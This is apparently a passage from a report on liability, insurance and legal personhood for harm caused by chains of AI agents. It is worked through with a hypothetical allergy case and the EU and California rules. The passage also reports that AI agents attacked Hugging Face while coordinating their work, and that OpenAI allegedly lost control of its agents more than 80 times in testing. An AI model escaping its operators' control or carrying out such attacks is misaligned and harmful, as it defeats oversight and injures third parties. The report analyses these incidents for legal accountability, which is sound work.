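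Someone who can prevent the mistake must pay the deductible. If the wholesaler's confusing catalogue causes most of the wrong orders, charging only the bakery gives the wholesaler no reason to fix the catalogue. It also affects the agent's developer only indirectly, when customers switch to agents that make fewer mistakes.

Charging for rollbacks can also discourage people from reporting problems. A bakery that faces a £350 deductible has no financial reason to report a mistake that costs £100, so other customers may keep making it. GovAI recommends testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which protect developers that report incidents early and candidly. A rollback scheme could apply the same idea by waiving the deductible for mistakes reported before the flour leaves the warehouse, when cancelling the order costs almost nothing.

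## Liability, compensation and insurance

Reversing a transaction often leaves some loss behind, and nobody can reverse an injury. Liability law determines who must pay for the remaining harm. It also gives companies that expect to pay for harm a reason to prevent it.

Suppose a diner with a severe nut allergy asks Company A's meal-planning agent to order her dinner. The agent plans the meal and finds two other agents to help. Company B's agent checks the ingredients and Company C's agent places the order. The kitchen has run out of one sauce, so C's agent accepts a substitute that contains nuts, and the diner ends up in hospital. A's agent had passed on the allergy as a preference, B's agent had checked only the original menu, and C's agent had not asked for a second check.

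### What a harmed person must prove

The diner could base a claim on negligence, product liability or agency law. The details differ between countries, but the chain of three companies makes each claim difficult.

To prove negligence, the diner must show that a company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused her injury. Company A could reply that it could not have foreseen the substitution, and Company C that it reasonably relied on Company B's check. Both replies might be true, and she does not have the records to test them.

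Product liability depends on whether a product was defective rather than whether its maker was careless. If a part is defective, both its maker and the maker of the finished product can be liable. Anita Srinivasan points out on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog that this rule assumes someone chose the parts in advance. Company A did not choose the other two agents. Its own agent found them during the task, so it is unclear whether A assembled one defective product or the diner used three separate products.

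Under agency law, a principal is responsible for what an agent does with the principal's authority, and an employer is responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Courts would have to extend these rules to software, which is not a legal person. Srinivasan argues that the link to a responsible principal breaks when agents choose other companies' agents by themselves. Under agency law, the kitchen might even hold the diner to the order, because she is the meal-planning agent's principal.

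Each claim also requires evidence of which agent did what, and current methods for finding the faulty agent are unreliable even with full records. Srinivasan wants regulators to make companies log every handoff between agents, including the instructions, the output and the developer of each agent. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that courts start with the more manageable question of when the work departed from what the user had authorised. If the diner approved a meal without nuts, that happened at the substitution. This would clear her of blame, but it would not settle how to divide blame between the companies.

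### Three operators and the cost of care

Suppose the three companies' agents together cause £1,500 of expected harm a year. Each company can spend £300 on a precaution that cuts this harm by £500, so each precaution is worth £200 more than it costs. If all three companies take the precaution, they spend £900 and prevent all the harm.

If nobody can tell which agent caused an injury, a court might divide the cost equally among the three companies. A company that spends £300 on care to prevent £500 of harm would then save only a third of that £500, or about £167. None of the three would take care, and the full £1,500 of harm would occur. If courts could attribute each injury to the right company, a careful company would save the whole £500, so all three would take care.

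An unequal division would not solve the problem. Suppose all three companies take care and then one stops, which raises the expected harm by £500. To deter every company from stopping, each company's own bill would have to rise by at least £300 when it stopped. Because nobody can tell which company stopped, the bills change in the same way whichever one it was. The three bills would therefore have to rise by at least £900 in total, but they only have to cover £500 of extra harm.

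This is an example of a general result by the economist Bengt Holmström. Rasmusen (1987) summarises it as a theorem that no contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can induce them to choose efficient levels of effort. Here the companies share harm instead of output. Equal division can still work for cheap precautions. If each precaution cost £150, a saving of £167 would be enough to justify it.

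Holmström (1982) proposed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that an outsider run an incentive scheme that does not balance the budget. For example, each of the three companies could pay for the full harm, with the diner compensated once and the state keeping the rest. Each company would then save £500 by taking care, even if nobody could tell which agent was at fault. But together the companies would pay three times over for any harm that care could not prevent, which might drive useful services out of the market.

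### Comparing the liability rules

The table applies several rules to the three companies. The last column adds the cost of precautions to the harm that still occurs.

| Rule | What a company saves by taking care | Companies that take care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | £167 | None | £1,500 |
| Each company pays for the harm its agent caused | £500 | All three | £900 |
| Negligence, if the court can see who took care | £500 | All three | £900 |
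| Joint and several liability, if one company always pays | £500 for that company, nothing for the others | One | £1,300 |
| The model vendor pays for everything | Nothing | None | £1,500 |
| Each company pays for the full harm | £500 | All three | £900 |

The negligence rule works here because the careless companies divide all the harm between them. Each careless company pays £500 whether one, two or three are careless, so taking care always saves a company £500. The court needs to know what precautions each company took, but not which agent caused the injury. It must also be willing to hold a careless company liable without the proof, usually required in ordinary negligence law, that the company's own agent caused the injury.

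Under joint and several liability, the diner can collect the full amount from any liable company, which can then ask the others to contribute. She does not have to prove each company's share or worry that one of them is bankrupt. But if the companies end up contributing equally, each again saves only £167 by taking care. If one rich company always pays and recovers nothing, it takes care and the others do not. That company would also gain by paying the others £300 each for their precautions, if it could check that they took them. Joint liability can therefore encourage companies to demand good records from their partners.

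The alternative is several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, warns that blame can shift from an AI system to its user. Suppose a jury puts 40% of the blame for a $100,000 injury on a user with no money and the rest on the AI company. Under several liability, the victim receives only $60,000. The study therefore favours joint and several liability among negligent deployers and users of generative AI. Its results suggest that jurors would be unlikely to blame an innocent company just so that someone could pay. It acknowledges that this change might slow AI deployment.

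Strict liability makes a company pay damages even if it took reasonable care. The diner doesn't have to prove carelessness, but strict liability doesn't determine how several companies divide the damages. If they split them equally, the incentive problem remains.

If all three agents run on one vendor's model, making the vendor liable gives the diner an obvious company to sue and the vendor a reason to improve its model. But the vendor did not decide whether C's agent should ask for a second check, and the companies that did would have no reason to spend £300 unless the vendor's contracts required it. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines also has no vendor to sue. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that when someone downstream removes a model's safeguards, the original developer's liability should fall and the deployer's or user's should rise.

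Srinivasan suggests another option, which is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible unless it can show otherwise. Company A would then have a reason to keep records and to work only with agents that keep them too. The presumption seems fair to A, since its agent chose the others, but it would be harsh on a small company that coordinates agents from much larger companies.

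Victims could also receive money from a common fund without proving who was at fault. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* cites the US fund for vaccine injuries, which pays about 60% of its awards through settlements, without a finding on whether the vaccine caused the injury. The paper proposes such funds in addition to liability. This makes sense because a fund with equal contributions would give the three companies no more reason to take care than an equal split would.

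### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has revised its product liability rules partly because of AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. However, an existing agent counts as a new product if an update or its own continued learning substantially modifies it.

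The European Union directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault. It treats software as a product, even if it runs in the cloud, and AI developers as manufacturers. A company that sells someone else's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

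A claimant must normally prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must also presume some facts in her favour, though the defendant can rebut these presumptions.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
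|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

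The second row includes products that lack legally required logging. The last row is especially useful against AI companies, because the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof difficult.

For a chain of agents, liability depends largely on what the directive calls the "manufacturer's control". Company A is liable for a defective component that it integrated into its product or allowed someone else to integrate. Making a connection technically possible does not count as consent, so Company A could argue that it never agreed to the use of B's and C's agents. The diner could reply that A did more than leave a connection open, because it designed its agent to find and use others. The directive does not directly address agents that choose their own partners, so courts will have to decide.

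She has another argument against Company A. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used with it. An agent that relabels an allergy as a preference before passing it on could be defective on its own. A manufacturer also remains liable for harm from unexpected behaviour if it designed the product to be able to develop such behaviour.

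Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and they cannot use a contract to avoid paying the victim. The maker of a defective component, possibly the model vendor, escapes liability if it proves that the fault lay in the design of the finished product. An attack by an outsider does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the harm, but the victim's carelessness can reduce it.

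The diner still has to identify someone to sue. The directive requires disclosure only from the opposing party, so if she sues Company A, national law determines whether she can obtain B's and C's logs. She has three years to sue, counted from when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and the responsible company. The three years therefore do not start while the agent's anonymity prevents her from identifying that company, but her right usually ends ten years after the product reached the market.

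Under the directive, individuals can claim for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property they do not use solely for work, and for damage to data they do not use for work at all. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, the owner can recover the cost of restoring them. Purely financial losses, privacy breaches and discrimination do not qualify. The directive would cover the diner's hospital bills but not the unwanted shirt, the bakery's £6,000 charge or the money lost to a scam agent.

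Contracts may leave those financial losses with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses their AI agents cause. The directive's ban on limiting liability by contract applies only to claims under the directive, so it does not prevent this.

The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new legislation in October 2026. Centre-right members replied that the EU's AI Act was enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

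### Liability law in US states

US liability law comes mainly from the states. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the victims' own carelessness caused them, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* now bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

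Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else was at fault. Srinivasan objects that the law does not specify which of several companies loses the defence. Read literally, it takes the defence away from all of them. The larger gap is that each company can still blame the others, and the law provides no method for dividing responsibility among them.

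*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes measuring the developer's share of liability by how the AI system was set up to behave at deployment, and the user's share by what the user did with it. It cites *Garcia*, in which a court refused to dismiss claims against a chatbot provider. The court distinguished the chatbot's words from its design, which included human-like mannerisms and lacked age checks. The decision suggests that US courts may treat an agent's design as a basis for liability, but it only allowed the case to continue.

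Nevada and Oregon generally limit each negligent defendant's liability to its own share of the damages, but *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* notes that both states keep joint and several liability for certain environmental harms, including toxic spills in Nevada. Legislators could treat harm from AI in the same way, and the comparison is reasonable where several companies contributed to harm that nobody can divide among them.

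### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about its precautions. The complaint rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

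The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give the state details of all the incidents. California makes two legal claims: that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair and unlawful business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the nuisance as a risk to the public, institutions and critical infrastructure.

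Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that he also seeks the return of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would come to only $200,000 per defendant. The total could be much higher if the court counted each customer OpenAI misled as a violation. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either sum.

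OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack. Bonta discussed the case again in his 22 November newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case was then less than a week old, and the court had not ruled on the claims.

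The suit shows how a state can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Civil penalties also need not equal the victims' losses, so they can strengthen the incentive to take care, as Holmström's outsider would. Because OpenAI was the agents' principal, operator and model vendor, the suit will not show how courts divide blame between companies.

### Insurance for agents

Insurance can fund compensation that the company at fault could not pay by itself. A policy for agents might cover claims from other people, such as the diner, and the operator's own losses, such as the cost of restoring files its agent deleted. The insurer must set premiums before it has much experience with either kind of claim.

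*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds that systematic records of insurance claims for agents do not yet exist, so it assigns losses to hypothetical scenarios, as insurers did for early cyber, terrorism and pandemic cover. It uses cyber insurance claims to help identify the types of cost and accounts of software failures to help identify what can go wrong. It checks the likely size of losses against outside records, but not their frequency, and does not present its results as final prices.

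An insurer that lacks data on how often agents cause harm can greatly underestimate its claims. Suppose an agent places 100,000 orders a year, and the insurer assumes that one in 50,000 will cause a £20,000 injury, so it expects to pay £40,000 a year. If the true rate is one in 10,000, it will pay £200,000. The insurer might confirm the £20,000 figure from other industries' records and still not learn that its assumed rate was five times too low.

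Shared defects also make losses harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance of a £100,000 claim in a given year. It expects to pay £1 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is below 1 in 500. But if all the operators use the same model and the claims come only from a flaw that would affect them all, there is a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims at once, which would cost £100 million. The expected cost is still £1 million a year, but the insurer would need far larger reserves. It could limit this risk by capping how many operators it covers that use the same model.

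Insurers can use certification to judge an operator's precautions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a recognised standard would help insurers decide which controls to check and issue policies faster. It argues that standards requiring a minimum test score are better, because the scores would also help insurers set prices. These benefits depend on certifiers checking honestly, and a good score from testing an agent alone may not predict how it behaves with other companies' agents.

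A policy can also let the insurer refuse a claim if the operator misrepresented its certification or let it lapse, as some cyber policies do. This gives the operator a reason to keep up its precautions, but it could leave the diner unpaid because of a lapse she knew nothing about. A law could require the insurer to pay her first and then recover the money from the operator.

Insurance could help solve the three-company problem if one insurer covered all three. The insurer would bear the whole £1,500 loss, so each precaution would save it £500. If it gave a £400 discount to each company that spends £300 on care, both the company and the insurer would be £100 better off per precaution. The insurer would need to verify the precautions, but not which agent caused an injury. If three separate insurers split the losses equally, each would save only about £167 per precaution and could not afford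 the discount.

### Legal personhood for agents

Another proposal is to let people sue an agent, or a company that agents run, as a legal person. Corporations already have this status, which lets them own property, make contracts and owe money separately from their shareholders. Hadfield and colleagues describe an "A-corp", which people would create and own but only agents would operate. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a law to recognise such companies, and the country's Congress was considering it in August 2026. In July, Delaware introduced a similar proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

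Supporters argue that legal personhood would give agents duties as well as rights. The law could require an A-corp to pay taxes, protect public safety and act in its principal's interests. Customers might also be more willing to deal with an agent-run business if they could sue it for breach of contract. Legislators could withhold from an A-corp some of the rights that a person or an ordinary company has.

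Hadfield and colleagues doubt that personhood is necessary, because existing law can already hold the people and companies behind an agent accountable. They also warn that owners could use personhood to shift their liability to the agent. Suppose an owner takes out an A-corp's profits each month and leaves £1,000 in its account. If the A-corp causes a £50,000 injury, the victim can collect only £1,000 unless the owner is also liable.

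A company with few assets also has less reason to take care. If one of the three companies in the earlier example had only £200 to lose, it would not spend £300 on precautions, even if courts could attribute every injury correctly. The objection is strong unless legislators require A-corps to hold enough money or insurance to cover likely claims, or make owners liable for any shortfall.

### Holding a group of agents responsible

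Personhood for one agent would not help much when the harm comes from many agents acting together. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List says that for a group to be an agent itself, it must have a representation of its environment, have goals, and be able to interact with its environment to pursue them. A well-organised company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a public space does not.

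The agents that attacked Hugging Face are more like a company than a crowd, since they shared information, divided up the work and pursued common aims. The ten agents that overloaded a shared service are more like a crowd, because each acted only for its own user. The diner's three agents fall in between, because they worked on one order but may not have had a shared understanding of what she needed.

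List is interested in groups partly because of "responsibility gaps", where nobody can trace a harm to a particular person. Corporate law fills some of these gaps by making the company pay even when no employee, manager or director is individually liable. He thinks this offers a template for AI, though it doesn't carry over directly. Tomašev and colleagues also see corporate law as a sign that the problem is tractable, but say that groups of agents would need their own technical and legal structures.

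List asks how anyone could sanction an AI group. A court can take a company's assets, but a team of agents that forms for one dinner order has no assets and may dissolve within minutes. When one company runs the whole group, as OpenAI did, a court can hold that company responsible. When several companies run it, they would have to provide the money for compensation, for example through a fund that every member of a marketplace pays into.

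Such a fund would let the diner recover her costs without proving which agent made her ill. But to encourage care, the fund would have to charge careless companies more, so it would need evidence of what each company had done.
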